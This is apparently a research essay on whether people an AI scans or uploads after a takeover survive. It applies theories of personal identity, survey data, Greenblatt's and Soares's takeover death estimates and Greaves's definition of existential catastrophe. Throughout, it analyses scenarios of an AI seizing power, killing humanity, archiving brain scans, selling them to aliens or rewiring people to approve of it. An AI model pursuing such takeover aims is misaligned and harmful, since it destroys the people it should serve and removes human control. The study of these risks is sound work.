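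The usual objection to the organism view is that people seem to go where their minds go. If surgeons moved Alice's cerebrum into another woman's empty skull, most of us would expect Alice to wake up there, even though the rest of her body could still be alive. Walker asks us to suppose we discovered that alien machines have always replaced everyone's body with a perfect copy each night. Someone who thinks that people are bodies would have to conclude that she came into existence last night. Walker expects that almost everyone would keep looking after their children, even though on this view they had only just met them. The case shows how we'd behave, but we'd probably behave that way whether or not we had survived the replacements, because the alternative would be unlivable.

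### Gradual replacement

Chalmers's argument for survival starts with gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with silicon that works identically, so after 100 months the whole brain is silicon. It seems absurd that any one month's operation killed him. If somebody insists that one did, the surgeons can use smaller steps, until the objector has to claim that replacing a single neuron kills a person. If no step killed him, he is still alive at the end. The surgeons could then do the whole replacement in hours, or in seconds. There seems to be no speed at which survival turns into death, so on this argument people also survive instant uploading, which is the limit of the sequence.

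Like many bad arguments about heaps of sand, this one relies on small steps that each look harmless but add up to a large change. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owner replaces its planks one by one remains the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch next to it is a new one. Similarly, in gradual uploading each chip works for a time beside the remaining neurons, whereas in Alice's case no part of the old brain ever works with the new one. Olson doubts that anyone believes gradual uploading could work and sudden uploading could not, because he can't see what would explain the difference. Chalmers seems closer to that position than Olson allows, since he is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading but only leans towards optimism about the sudden kind, and would hesitate before trying it.

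An AI that scans people while killing them, or collects their brains afterwards, uploads them suddenly. An AI that took over slowly could upload people gradually. Chalmers would expect more people to survive gradual uploading, though it's difficult to see why an AI would take the trouble.

### Souls and further facts

Some philosophers think that all these theories leave out the fact that matters most. Suppose the AI tells Alice before the scan that it will make two emulations, torture one and treat the other kindly. She will want to know which one she is going to be. Even if she learned everything about each one's hardware, data and memories, she would still seem not to know. Richard Swinburne has used a similar example, with halves of a brain instead of emulations, to argue that being Alice is a further fact beyond the physical and psychological ones. On his account, that fact is the presence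 of a particular soul.

On this view, exactly one of the two women might be Alice, or neither might be. Walker remarks that a dualist could even allow that computers have souls, but they wouldn't get them from a scan, which records only the brain. Nobody could ever find out whether either woman was Alice, and both would sincerely claim to be her. If souls can come and go without affecting memory or behaviour, we also have no evidence that each of us kept the same soul last night. Alice's question may feel real only because she is used to having one future.

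*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who hope to be uploaded rely on two incompatible views of identity. They want uploading because they themselves would live longer, but survival matters in that way only if identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity. They think uploading is possible because they take people to be just patterns, which denies that identity is a further fact.

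### People as patterns

Ray Kurzweil, Daniel Dennett and Nick Bostrom have all described people as patterns of information. Walker makes the idea precise by distinguishing a type from its tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, those are twenty tokens of one type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play still exists because there are other copies. Walker suggests that "Alice" is ambiguous in the same way. On this view, the token that was born and had a childhood died on the scanner, but the type can be in both the garden and the kitchen without contradiction, just as two people can both own *Hamlet*.

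Walker claims that his account explains why people hesitate at a machine that destroys and rebuilds them. They would lose the token, and a slightly shorter journey is not worth that loss. In the stroke case, the gain is large enough. In a later paper, *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, he uses the same distinction to address legal and moral responsibility. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind. He points out that the leading theories of identity treat the mind as a particular concrete thing, and thinks Chalmers's defense of uploading fails because it doesn't make the mind abstract.

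Olson replies that abstract objects don't do anything. When somebody moves chairs from a square into a circle, the square arrangement doesn't become round; a different arrangement replaces it. Alice used to fall asleep, wake up and change her mind, so she can't be an arrangement. At most she was a particular thing arranged in a certain way, which is also true of a stone. A pattern theorist could answer that only tokens think, and that "Alice is thinking" is short for "a token of Alice is thinking". That seems to me a fair reading of Walker, but it implies that whoever was afraid on the scanner was the token, which died.

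The pattern view gives its least clear answer when the scan is never run. A copy of *Hamlet* on a shelf is still a token of the play, and Walker writes of backup files that would let a person recover from a piano falling on her. But the properties he lists as important to being a particular person include thought, emotion and consciousness, and a file has none of these, so the scan may be closer to a musical score than to a performance. A pattern theorist also can't say that a person survives just because the type exists with or without tokens, since Alice would then survive even if the AI burned the archive, and nobody in history would ever have died.

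### Parfit on what matters in survival

Derek Parfit's view implies that it doesn't matter which emulation is Alice. In his main example, surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Suppose you would survive if only one half lived, whichever half it was. If both live, you can't be identical to both resulting people, and nothing favours either, so you are neither. Yet your relation to each is as good as it would have been if the other had died, so it would be a mistake to fear division as you fear death. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. What matters is a psychological relation he called relation R, which one person can have to several later people.

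This means the kitchen woman changes nothing important for Alice, who has relation R to the garden woman both before and after the second machine starts. Whether we then say that Alice is alive is a choice of words, because we already know everything that happened. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the argument against uploading is to treat the copies as a case of division like this, though he notes that it leaves awkward questions about who owns the house when an original and an emulation are both alive.

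Parfit held that being copied is about as good as ordinary survival, which implies that ordinary survival is only about as good as being copied. He found this liberating, but someone who thinks a copied person dies and is replaced by a lookalike may find it bleak. *You Survive Teletransportation* (2022) likewise argues that being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere does not differ in any relevant way from living through an ordinary day. Walker reports that even Parfit still had some doubt about whether he would survive teletransportation.

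Relation R also comes in degrees. Alice shares more memories and intentions with the woman who wakes in the garden than with whoever is there after ten thousand simulated years. Parfit would say that what matters to Alice is mostly present at first and then fades, even if the program never stops. But relation R requires a later person to whom Alice is connected. While the scan is in storage, nobody has Alice's memories. If the AI never runs it, nobody ever will, and the archive preserves nothing of what Parfit thought mattered to her.

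### What philosophers and other people believe

*Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes an imagined 2110 in which people look back on grandparents who could have preserved their brains but refused because they couldn't accept that they were physical machines. The title calls this refusal bad philosophy, but it is common among philosophers.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey went to 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. According to PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, the question on uploading was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" It was an additional question, compulsory for a random sixth of respondents and optional for the rest, and about 1,000 people answered it. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.4% gave another response, such as that the question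 has no definite answer. Making the question optional for most respondents doesn't seem to have distorted the result much, since the figures were similar among people who had to answer.

These votes also reflect views about consciousness. The wording doesn't stipulate that the emulation is conscious, so someone who thinks it would have no inner life should answer "death" whatever her theory of persons. In the same survey, only 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, while 26.8% rejected it. Philosophers were less pessimistic about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person in flesh from new matter than about uploading, with 40.1% answering "death" and 35.2% "survival". The restored population is closer to the teletransporter case than to uploading, so many philosophers who think Alice doesn't survive in the simulated garden may think she would survive in a new body.

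Respondents' views on whether a person survives teletransportation roughly match their theories of personal identity. In the 2009 survey, Chalmers reports, supporters of a psychological view favoured survival over death by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12% and further-fact theorists favoured death by 47% to 33%. In the 2020 survey, 43.7% of respondents accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view and 14.9% a further-fact view. The two surveys sampled different populations and counted answers differently, so their totals don't reveal a trend.

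People interested in having themselves frozen are more hopeful. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. The writer found this baffling and wondered whether they would accept a 1% risk of dying now to avoid a 1% risk to the simulated person in 200 years. The question is closer to Parfit's than to the philosophers', since it concerns how much people care rather than who is who. The respondents chose to take part, and few people who expect uploading to kill them have a reason to be interested.

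Experiments on the general public have mostly measured whether people approve of uploading, not whether they think the uploaded person survives. One team ran four studies with 952 participants in total, using stories about a scientist who uploads his mind. People with stronger concerns about purity and more sensitivity to sexual disgust condemned him more, while people who were more anxious about death approved more. *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload* quotes a passage from the paper reporting that participants didn't see him as dying or committing suicide, although he lost his body. This suggests that ordinary people are less pessimistic than philosophers, but the scientist chose to upload himself, and participants might have judged differently if a robot had done it to him.

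Other researchers have tested people's intuitions about the traditional puzzles. Sara Weaver and John Turri found that people will say one person is in two places at once, a view that branching theorists hold and that most philosophers had assumed nobody would accept. In an experiment on body swaps, participants had to decide which patient should die, and their answers tended to follow moral character. If moral character is what people care about, an AI that edits the emulations' values could destroy Alice in their eyes while leaving all her memories in place. Protzko et al. (2023) asked whether a person's debts and duties follow the mind, follow the body or are divided between the two after mind and body are separated.

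It is unclear how much weight such judgements deserve. Bernard Williams noticed in 1970 that people can react in opposite ways to the same case when it is described differently. If you hear that you and another man will swap bodies, and that one body will then be tortured, you'll want it to be your old one. If you hear instead that somebody will erase your memories, give you another man's, and then torture you, you'll be terrified. Yet the same things happen to your old body in both stories. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* describes experiments designed to test whether people really are inconsistent about such cases, and whether the cause is bias or something in the cases themselves. Until that is clear, majority opinion about uploading is weak evidence about what happens to Alice.

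### Verdicts on the people in each case

The verdicts below assume that emulations are conscious and that the AI gives each scanned person one emulation in the hosted population or one body in the restored population.

| Theory | Sealed archive | Sampled archive | Hosted population | Restored population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, no branching | Don't survive | Survive during runs, unless the AI starts more than one life from a scan | Survive | Survive |
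| Branching identity | Don't survive | Survive in every run, while it lasts | Survive | Survive |
| Closest continuer | Don't survive | Survive during runs, unless two emulations tie | Survive | Survive |
| Organism | Don't survive | Don't survive | Don't survive | Don't survive; the new people are different organisms |
| Further fact | The archive makes no difference | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
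| Pattern | Survive at most as a record | Type survives in every run; original token is dead | Type survives; original token is dead | Type survives; original token is dead |
| Parfit | Nothing that matters continues | What matters continues during each run, however many there are | What matters continues but fades over very long lives | What matters continues |

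## Extinction as the death of every person

If Alice really does wake up in the AI's simulated garden, it would be odd to tell her that humanity is extinct. She could point out that there is at least one human left. Somebody who thinks that humanity consists of persons, and that persons can survive being scanned, could turn her reply into an argument:

1. Humanity is extinct only if every human person is dead.
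2. A person whose scan can be run is not dead.
3. So humanity is not extinct as long as the AI keeps a runnable scan of somebody.

The claim that humanity is not extinct as long as scanned minds can be run covers the sealed archive as well as the hosted population, because the AI can run a scan even if it never does. A more cautious version would replace "can be run" with "are running" and claim only that emulations prevent extinction.

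### Humanity and its members

The argument implies that one living person is enough for humanity to exist, which is consistent with ordinary usage and the Red List. Languages are similar. Eyak, an Alaskan language, died out in 2008 with its last native speaker, Marie Smith Jones. The linguist Michael Krauss had compiled a dictionary that people can still study, but a language with no speakers is extinct even if it has a dictionary.

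So a single running emulation of Alice would be enough to keep humanity from being extinct, provided that she is a human person. Strangely, if the AI in the sampled archive wakes her for an hour every century, humanity exists for an hour every century. A defender of the argument can accept this, but then we learn very little about how humanity is doing from the fact that it isn't extinct.

A group of biological humans who can't have children will be gone in about a century, which is why we treat a childless population as doomed. Emulations need not age, so eight billion of them could go on indefinitely without anyone new. On the person-based definition, humanity would continue because there would still be people. Some people will feel that a humanity without children has lost something essential, since every earlier generation had raised another, but that is an objection to what humanity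 has become and doesn't show that it is extinct.

A better objection is that a group can end while all its members live. An orchestra is gone if its musicians all survive a fire but never play together again. If humanity is like an orchestra, it would have ended if all that remained were eight billion scans on separate drives, even if each scanned person were somehow alive. However, people scattered over remote islands, unaware of one another, would still be humanity, so humanity doesn't seem to require its members to do anything together. The islanders differ from the people on separate drives, though, in that they still lead lives.

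The phrase "human person" causes more trouble, because a person may survive without staying human, as the comparison with biological extinction showed. If a human person has to be a human organism, then humanity is extinct only if all such persons are dead, but running Alice's scan doesn't produce such a person. If a human person is anyone who used to be a human organism, the archive supplies billions, but it's no longer clear that their survival keeps humanity going. Everyone might change over a million years into beings with no bodies, no language and no interest in each other, who remember being human roughly as you remember being a toddler. Nobody would have died, but it would be natural to say that there were no humans any more.

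The defender's best option is probably to require a human mind instead of a human body. When Alice wakes in the garden, she has human jokes, fears and grudges, so she meets this requirement. She might no longer meet it after ten thousand years, or after the AI has edited her a few times.

### Dead, dormant and recorded

The idea that people with runnable scans aren't dead gets much of its appeal from medical cases. Nobody thinks a patient under deep anaesthesia has died, though she feels nothing. Patients whom surgeons cool until their brains show no electrical activity aren't dead either, because doctors can bring them back. The AI can bring Alice back too, if emulations are conscious and are the same people who were scanned.

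Frozen embryos strengthen the case that a living thing can survive dormancy. An embryo in liquid nitrogen has almost no biological activity, but some embryos have developed into healthy babies after about thirty years in storage. People don't generally think those embryos died when they were frozen in the 1990s and were replaced by new ones when they were thawed.

In both examples, the thing that stops is also the thing that starts again. The patient keeps her brain and the embryo keeps its living cells, as a stored seed does, whereas all that remains of Alice is a file. Her case is closer to one in which a laboratory sequences an embryo's DNA, destroys the embryo, and years later uses the sequence to build a matching one. Most parents would say that the laboratory had destroyed their embryo and made it a twin. A psychological theorist will reply that embryos are a poor guide because they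 have no memories or character for a record to preserve. That's fair, but then the comparison with freezing gives no independent support to the claim that Alice is dormant, since it assumes a theory on which a person, unlike an embryo, can survive being stored only as a file.

Supporters of cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope of reviving them, need a definition of death that requires more than a stopped heart. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed an information-theoretic definition, under which a person is dead only when the brain structures that hold her memory and personality are so damaged, as by cremation, that nobody could recover them even in principle. A patient whose heart stopped an hour ago may therefore not be dead yet.

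Under this definition, an accurate scan in the archive is enough to keep Alice from being dead, even if no one ever runs it. But the definition then counts too many people as not dead. Suppose a clinic scans Alice harmlessly on Monday and a bus runs her over on Friday. By this definition the bus didn't kill her, because the clinic still has all her information except four days of memories. Her family would still hold a funeral. The phrase "in principle" causes another problem. As we understand physics, information doesn't seem to be destroyed, only scattered beyond any practical hope of collection, so on a literal reading even cremated people aren't dead.

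Merkle's definition makes more sense as a test of when a person can no longer be rescued. If the information is gone, no technology can bring Alice back. But it doesn't follow that she is alive whenever the information exists, just as having a house's blueprints doesn't mean the house is standing.

Doctors already face a small version of the sealed archive problem. In the United States, the usual legal standard for death is the irreversible end of circulation and breathing, or of all brain function. When doctors withdraw life support from some organ donors, they wait a few minutes after the heart stops and then declare death. They could perhaps restart some of these hearts, but nobody will try, because the patient or her family has refused resuscitation. Critics therefore say the loss of circulation is not yet irreversible. Defenders say it is enough that the loss is permanent, meaning that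 it won't be reversed.

By the defenders' standard, everyone in a sealed archive is dead, because nobody will ever bring them back. By the critics' standard they might not be, so an AI could keep eight billion people from being dead by maintaining hard drives it never reads. The defenders' standard, permanence, is closer to what people want to know when they ask whether someone has died. Awkwardly, it also means that whether Alice is dead in 2040 can depend on what the AI does in 2400. If the AI never runs her scan, the archive only ever held a record of her. If it does, some will say she was dormant all along and others that she died and came back, though on a psychological theory that difference is mostly verbal.

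The argument from persons fails for the sealed archive, and whether it works for running scans depends on which theory of personal identity is right.

### Greenblatt's definitions

To estimate how many people an AI takeover would kill, Ryan Greenblatt had to decide how to count uploads. In footnotes to his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, he counts an upload as a death only if the person didn't consent and "wouldn't be fine with this on reflection". That includes someone who objects only because she strongly dislikes what happens to her after the upload. He also counts someone as dead, even if her body is alive, when an AI modifies her without informed consent and she would consider the result as bad as death or it effectively turns her into an extremely different person. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it.

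Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction if "literally every human in this universe is dead," this happens within 300 years of the AI takeover, and the takeover caused it. He doesn't count it as extinction if humans make an informed decision to stop existing or to turn themselves into something very inhuman. He also sets aside cases where the AI later simulates humans who have no real causal connection to people alive now.

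Under Greenblatt's definitions, extinction requires everyone to be dead, so one person who accepts having been uploaded is enough to prevent it. In a hosted population of eight billion with decent lives, somebody would surely accept having been uploaded. If 90% never would, more than seven billion people would have died, but humanity would not be extinct. A hosted population would count as extinct only if its situation were so bad that nobody in it could accept it.

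The 300-year limit presumably excludes remote consequences of a takeover, but it gives odd results for an archive. If the AI runs a hosted population for 250 years and then deletes it, the takeover has caused extinction, but if it deletes the population after 350 years, it hasn't. An AI could also cause extinction without killing anyone, by preventing all births and letting everyone die of old age.

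The footnotes don't cover scans that the AI never runs. Greenblatt describes uploading as digitizing and emulating a brain, so it is unclear whether someone whose brain is digitized but never emulated counts as uploaded. A commenter under the Redwood Research post raised nearly the same case, in which an AI keeps people as paused uploads until it meets an alien civilization that values them. The commenter thought these people were effectively dead, since the AI would probably never meet such a civilization. Someone, apparently Greenblatt, agreed in a reply that uploads nobody ever unpauses count as deaths, and added that running a few takes so few resources that an AI with any motive to do it would. On that reading, the sealed archive is extinction. The sampled archive very likely is too, since anybody the AI stops for good is dead even if she would have accepted being uploaded.

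#### Can approval decide whether someone died?

Suppose the AI scans Alice and her brother Tom, their bodies die, and it runs both scans in the same garden. On reflection, Alice would accept this and Tom never would, so Greenblatt would count Alice as alive and Tom as dead. But a man in the garden has Tom's memories and is complaining about what the AI did to him. If he is Tom, Tom isn't dead, and if he isn't, it's hard to see how Alice's approval could have made the woman next to him Alice.

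Whether Alice and Tom approved settles whether the AI wronged them. If people are organisms, as Olson argues, Alice approved of something that killed her, as people who choose assisted dying do. If a person goes wherever her mind goes, Tom survived, but the AI still seriously wronged him by acting without his approval, as a kidnapper wrongs a hostage he keeps alive.

The rule about people who dislike what happens afterwards is even harder to accept as an account of death. Suppose Tom would have accepted being put in a garden but not in a prison cell. The AI could then decide whether the scan had killed him by choosing where to put him, possibly years later. A patient whose life is unpleasant after an operation may wish he had died, but that isn't evidence that he did.

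Greenblatt's condition has two merits. First, it works as a rule for counting. He writes that he is including these outcomes within death, and since he was trying to estimate how much people would lose, it makes sense to group outcomes they would regard as equally bad. Second, it avoids having to pick a theory of personal identity. Someone who believes that uploading kills will presumably not accept it, and someone who believes that it doesn't may accept it, so each person gets the verdict that fits her own view. This is fair to people who disagree, but it doesn't settle which of them is right. If Alice's reflection consists of asking whether the woman in the garden will be her, her approval depends on the answer and so can't provide it. If she asks, as Parfit would, whether she'll keep what matters to her about surviving, her own verdict has more authority, but the question is no longer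 about death.

Even as a rule for counting, the condition is hard to apply. One commenter imagined that the AI lets people choose between death, a modest life on Earth and a vastly better life as uploads. Most might choose uploading, but the commenter considered that ambiguous consent at best. They thought that most fully informed people wouldn't call uploading death, while most people with their present beliefs would consider it more like death than not. So the count depends on how much we assume people's views would change, and an AI might claim to know better than they do what they'd want after a month's thought. Another commenter bet that many religious people who expect their souls to live on would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens. It is unclear whether reflection would, or should, change their minds.

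Greenblatt admitted in the comments that uploads that people would later be fine with are messy to classify. He didn't think it mattered much, because counting every upload without informed consent as a death would barely change his numbers.

### Saved brain states and the word "death"

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he argued that an AI indifferent to humans would kill them because it could use the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and because humans left alone might build a rival AI.

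In the first comment, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the chance of billions of deaths was closer to 50% than 99%. Like Greenblatt, he argued that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against doing so would decide the outcome. He thought humanity was more likely to die because AIs were fighting each other, or because a weak AI needed to remove a threat.

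Soares brought up brain scans in his reply to Christiano's comment, which hadn't mentioned them. He agreed it was plausible that an AI would save our brain states and sell them to aliens, but he left this out of the basic argument because people who ask why an AI would kill us aren't usually thinking about that possibility. He also said that if an AI cared slightly about something like humans and built an optimized facsimile of them, he would still count it as having killed us.

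One commenter objected that putting humans in an alien zoo was much the same as leaving them alone and taking over the rest of the universe. To this commenter, Soares seemed to have moved from arguing that the AI would kill us to arguing that the outcome would be bad even if it didn't. Another said that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant universe. This commenter argued that if people probably wouldn't be killed, telling them that they almost certainly would be meant frightening them with something false.

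Soares answered that he hadn't thought much about the details, but that every plausible continuation of humanity he could see went through something he counted "pretty squarely as 'death'". He meant that everyone's bodies burn and they go on to whatever afterlives are in store. He accepted that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he meant that it would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology. But he saw no need to add a caveat about aliens restoring people, because most people profess belief in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

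As a defence of how to word a warning, this is convincing. A Christian can warn you about an oncoming train without adding that your soul is immortal. It also raises a problem for the argument from persons. If everyone who has died is in heaven, then in one sense no person has ever been lost, and an asteroid that killed everybody tomorrow wouldn't make humanity extinct. Yet most Christians would presumably call that human extinction. A defender could borrow Greenblatt's restriction to humans "in this universe", which would exclude heaven but not a computer orbiting another star. That seems reasonable, though it shows that extinction depends partly on where people are as well as whether they exist.

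Soares uses "death" to describe what happens to people's bodies, so a psychological theorist could agree with him about every event and still think that the people carry on afterwards. By contrast, one commenter, who at first put 50% on a takeover AI killing more than 99% of people, explicitly didn't count an AI that cryonically preserved everyone's brains and revived people later. This could be because a frozen brain is still the original brain, whereas Soares was talking about saved states, or the two may just use the word "kill" differently. They don't seem to disagree about what the AI would do.

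### How far an archive moves the 25%

Greenblatt thinks extinction is about 25% likely if AI takes over, a figure he gets by adding guesses about different causes. He puts about 15% on extinction as a side effect of the AI's industrial expansion, about 4% on the AI actively wanting to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and 5% on the takeover itself causing extinction if expansion doesn't. In the 75% of outcomes without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is about 50% overall.

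The following calculation shows how much an archive could change the first figure. It replaces Greenblatt's consent condition with uncertainty about whether scanned people survive, and treats his 25% as the chance that every human body dies. On his view that chance must be a little higher, since he doesn't count uploads as deaths when people accept them, but his remark that uploads make little difference suggests the gap is small.

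The estimate also depends on the share of those outcomes in which the AI leaves a running archive, and on the credence that scanned people survive as emulations and still count as human persons. Both values are assumptions made for illustration. The chance that no human person survives is then 25% × (1 − share × credence).

| Assumed share of extinction outcomes with a running archive | Assumed credence in survival: 25% | 50% | 90% |
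|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 24% | 23% |
| 30% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| 50% | 22% | 19% | 14% |

A 25% credence that people survive uploading is close to the share of philosophers who accepted or leaned towards that view in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. At that credence, the archive makes little difference, since even if half of the outcomes in which AI kills everyone included one, a 25% estimate of extinction would fall by only about three points. To halve that estimate, you have to be confident that uploading preserves people and think that more than half of the AIs that kill everyone would go on to run the scans.

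The figures in the table are averages over whether scanned people survive, a philosophical question that has the same answer in every outcome. With an archive in 30% of outcomes, the chance that no human person survives is 17.5% if scanned people survive and 25% if they don't. The 21% in the middle of the table is an average of the two, because we don't know which is correct.

The share with a running archive is at least as uncertain. Greenblatt would presumably choose a low number, because he thinks an AI willing to spend resources on uploads would usually keep people's bodies alive too. One of his commenters expected the reverse, arguing that an AI that doesn't yet know who might buy humans would do best to store them, because it could sell scans to the widest range of buyers and rebuild the solar system later for anyone who wanted the original setting. But people in storage aren't running,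 and if no buyer turned up, this would be a sealed archive.

The archive would also be smaller if the killing were chaotic. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, John Clark Levin argues that humans would fight back once they saw what was happening, and that either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He thinks outcomes in between are rare, just as airliner crashes seldom kill about half the passengers. An AI fighting a war of extermination might not have robots to spare for scanning the dead before their brains decayed.

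Levin estimates that about 89% of people would die, on average, if there were a takeover. The same adjustment can't be made to his chance of extinction, because his 29% figure, which isn't conditional on takeover, covers both outright extinction and the survival of a tiny fraction of humanity in zoo-like conditions.

An archive affects expected deaths differently from the chance of extinction. Suppose 30% of the extinction outcomes include an archive and the credence that a scanned person survives is 50%. If the AI scanned everybody, expected deaths would fall from about 50% to about 46% of the population. If it scanned only one person in ten in time, expected deaths would fall by less than half a percentage point, but the chance of extinction would still drop to 21%, because one surviving person is enough to prevent extinction.

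Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In the comments, he put maybe 35% on rapid industrial expansion killing more than half of humanity or doing something similarly bad to them, and maybe 25% on something "effectively like extinction". The 25% apparently covers expansion alone, for which he had originally given 15%. He wrote that much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. This ten-point rise is larger than the archive's effect in all but one of the table's nine combinations.

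## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential

If the AI spared one village, fenced it in and took the rest of the universe, humanity would not be extinct in the ordinary sense, but the villagers would have lost nearly everything that humans might have gone on to do. Researchers call this an existential catastrophe, and most define it by what could still happen afterwards, not by who is left. That definition seems to make the archive more important, because somebody might run the scans one day.

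### The definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he changed this to a threat of the premature extinction of such life or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". "Premature" means before technological maturity, when a civilization's productive capacity and control over nature are close to the highest it could ever reach.

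In 2015 the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord replaced potential with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. They defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Ord went back to potential in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, where an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He left the threshold for destruction vague. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his explanation that the greater part of our potential must be gone, but that some "remote chance of recovery" may remain.

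In a paper on these definitions, circulated in 2023 and published in *The Monist* in 2024, Hilary Greaves defines existential catastrophe as "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". She first considers and rejects a simpler definition, the extinction of the human species. Humanity has to end eventually, and its end would be no catastrophe if it had lasted as long as physics allows. The species also matters less than it seems to, since our distant descendants might belong to another one without anything having gone wrong.

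Greaves improves the candidate definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Under this version, conscious emulations on a computer orbiting another star would prevent extinction, since location doesn't matter, but unrelated aliens would not. But the definition leaves out disasters that humanity survives, such as a permanent world dictatorship under which most people are miserable, or a nuclear war after which advanced technology never returns. She therefore looks for a definition that covers anything about as bad as premature extinction.

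### Possible futures and probable ones

"Potential" could mean the value of the best future that remains possible. In that case, humanity would have lost none of its potential in the takeover as long as the AI keeps the archive of scans, because somebody could still bring everyone back and give them control of the stars.

Greaves argues that this reading is too generous because hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even with no archive, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If a bare possibility were enough to preserve our potential, nothing could destroy it. Her more realistic case is *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, in which a global dictatorship has technology that will very probably keep it in power until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. The best possible future is as good as it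 was before the takeover, but the takeover is surely an existential catastrophe. An archive that the AI will almost certainly never open is a similar escape hatch, except that the people inside can't try to get out.

Ord has also considered defining humanity's potential as the value we could expect if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophes because humanity won't follow that course. The definition hardly makes sense for a sealed archive, since people who exist only as files can't act.

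Greaves concludes that a definition of humanity's potential has to include how likely the good futures are. She thinks potential defined this way is the same as expected value, and that the term "expected value" would be less confusing.

### Greaves's test

In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

V is the value of the whole future, and E[V] is its expected value on the evidence available before the event. E_C[V] is the expected value if the event C happened, and E_X[V] is the expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if it would lose more than a fraction α (alpha) of the expected value that such an extinction would lose. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% is reasonable too.

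Since only differences in value matter, we can set the expected value of the future before the takeover at 1 and its value after extinction at 0. Suppose the AI kills everyone and keeps an archive of their scanned minds. Let r be the probability that somebody restores these people, and f the value of the restored future on this scale. If nothing else in the future has any value, the expected value after the takeover is r × f, and the loss is 1 − r × f.

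| Chance of restoration (r) | Worth of the restored future (f) | Loss | Catastrophe at α = 50%? | Catastrophe at α = 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| 20% | 1 | 80% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 1 | 40% | No | No |
| 20% | 0.3 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 0.3 | 82% | Yes | No |

The archive has to preserve only a tenth of the expected value to keep the takeover from being an existential catastrophe if α is 90%, but half of it if α is 50%. Greaves says that the value of α is somewhat arbitrary, and that this is appropriate because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. So when r = 20% and f = 1, people who agree on every fact and value can still disagree about whether to call the takeover an existential catastrophe.

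The AI might also run emulations that suffer. If s is the expected badness of their lives, on the same scale, the loss becomes 1 − r × f + s. With r at 20%, f at 1 and s at 0.15, the loss is 95%, and the takeover is a catastrophe at either setting. If s is larger than r × f, the archive makes the outcome worse than painless extinction. Greaves requires the loss to be permanent because of cases like the following. A sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people who have no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. Similarly, an AI that tormented emulations for a century and then completely restored humanity might cause an enormous loss but not an existential catastrophe in her sense.

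#### Takeovers that people expected

The result also depends on how likely people thought a takeover was beforehand. Suppose a pessimist thought there was an 80% chance of a takeover that leaves an archive. She puts r at 20% and thinks a restored future would be as good as one with no takeover. If that good future is worth 1, she expected 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 before the takeover and expects 0.2 after it. She has lost 44% of the value she expected, so for her the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe at either setting. Someone with the same view of restoration who had thought a takeover almost impossible would have lost about 80%.

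Greaves accepts that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on the evaluator's evidence, but it's odd that a disaster would be less of a catastrophe because people saw it coming. This oddity arises only if the archive offers some chance of restoration, because without one the loss is 100%, however likely the takeover seemed.

### What a restored future would be worth

Setting f at 1 favors the archive, because before the takeover humanity had some chance of settling a large part of the universe. Bostrom estimates that Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, or 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower bound for the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans, or 10⁵⁴ if most minds ran on computers.

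If value is proportional to the number of good years that people live, a restored population that stays on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ of the 10³⁴ years, so f would be about one ten-quadrillionth. Even if humanity had only a one-in-a-million chance of settling the universe, f would be about one in ten billion, and the takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if restoration were certain. Greenblatt guessed that keeping humans as uploads might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, which on this way of counting would give the hosted population roughly a trillionth of the value. To avoid a catastrophe, the AI would have to return much of the universe as well as restore the people.

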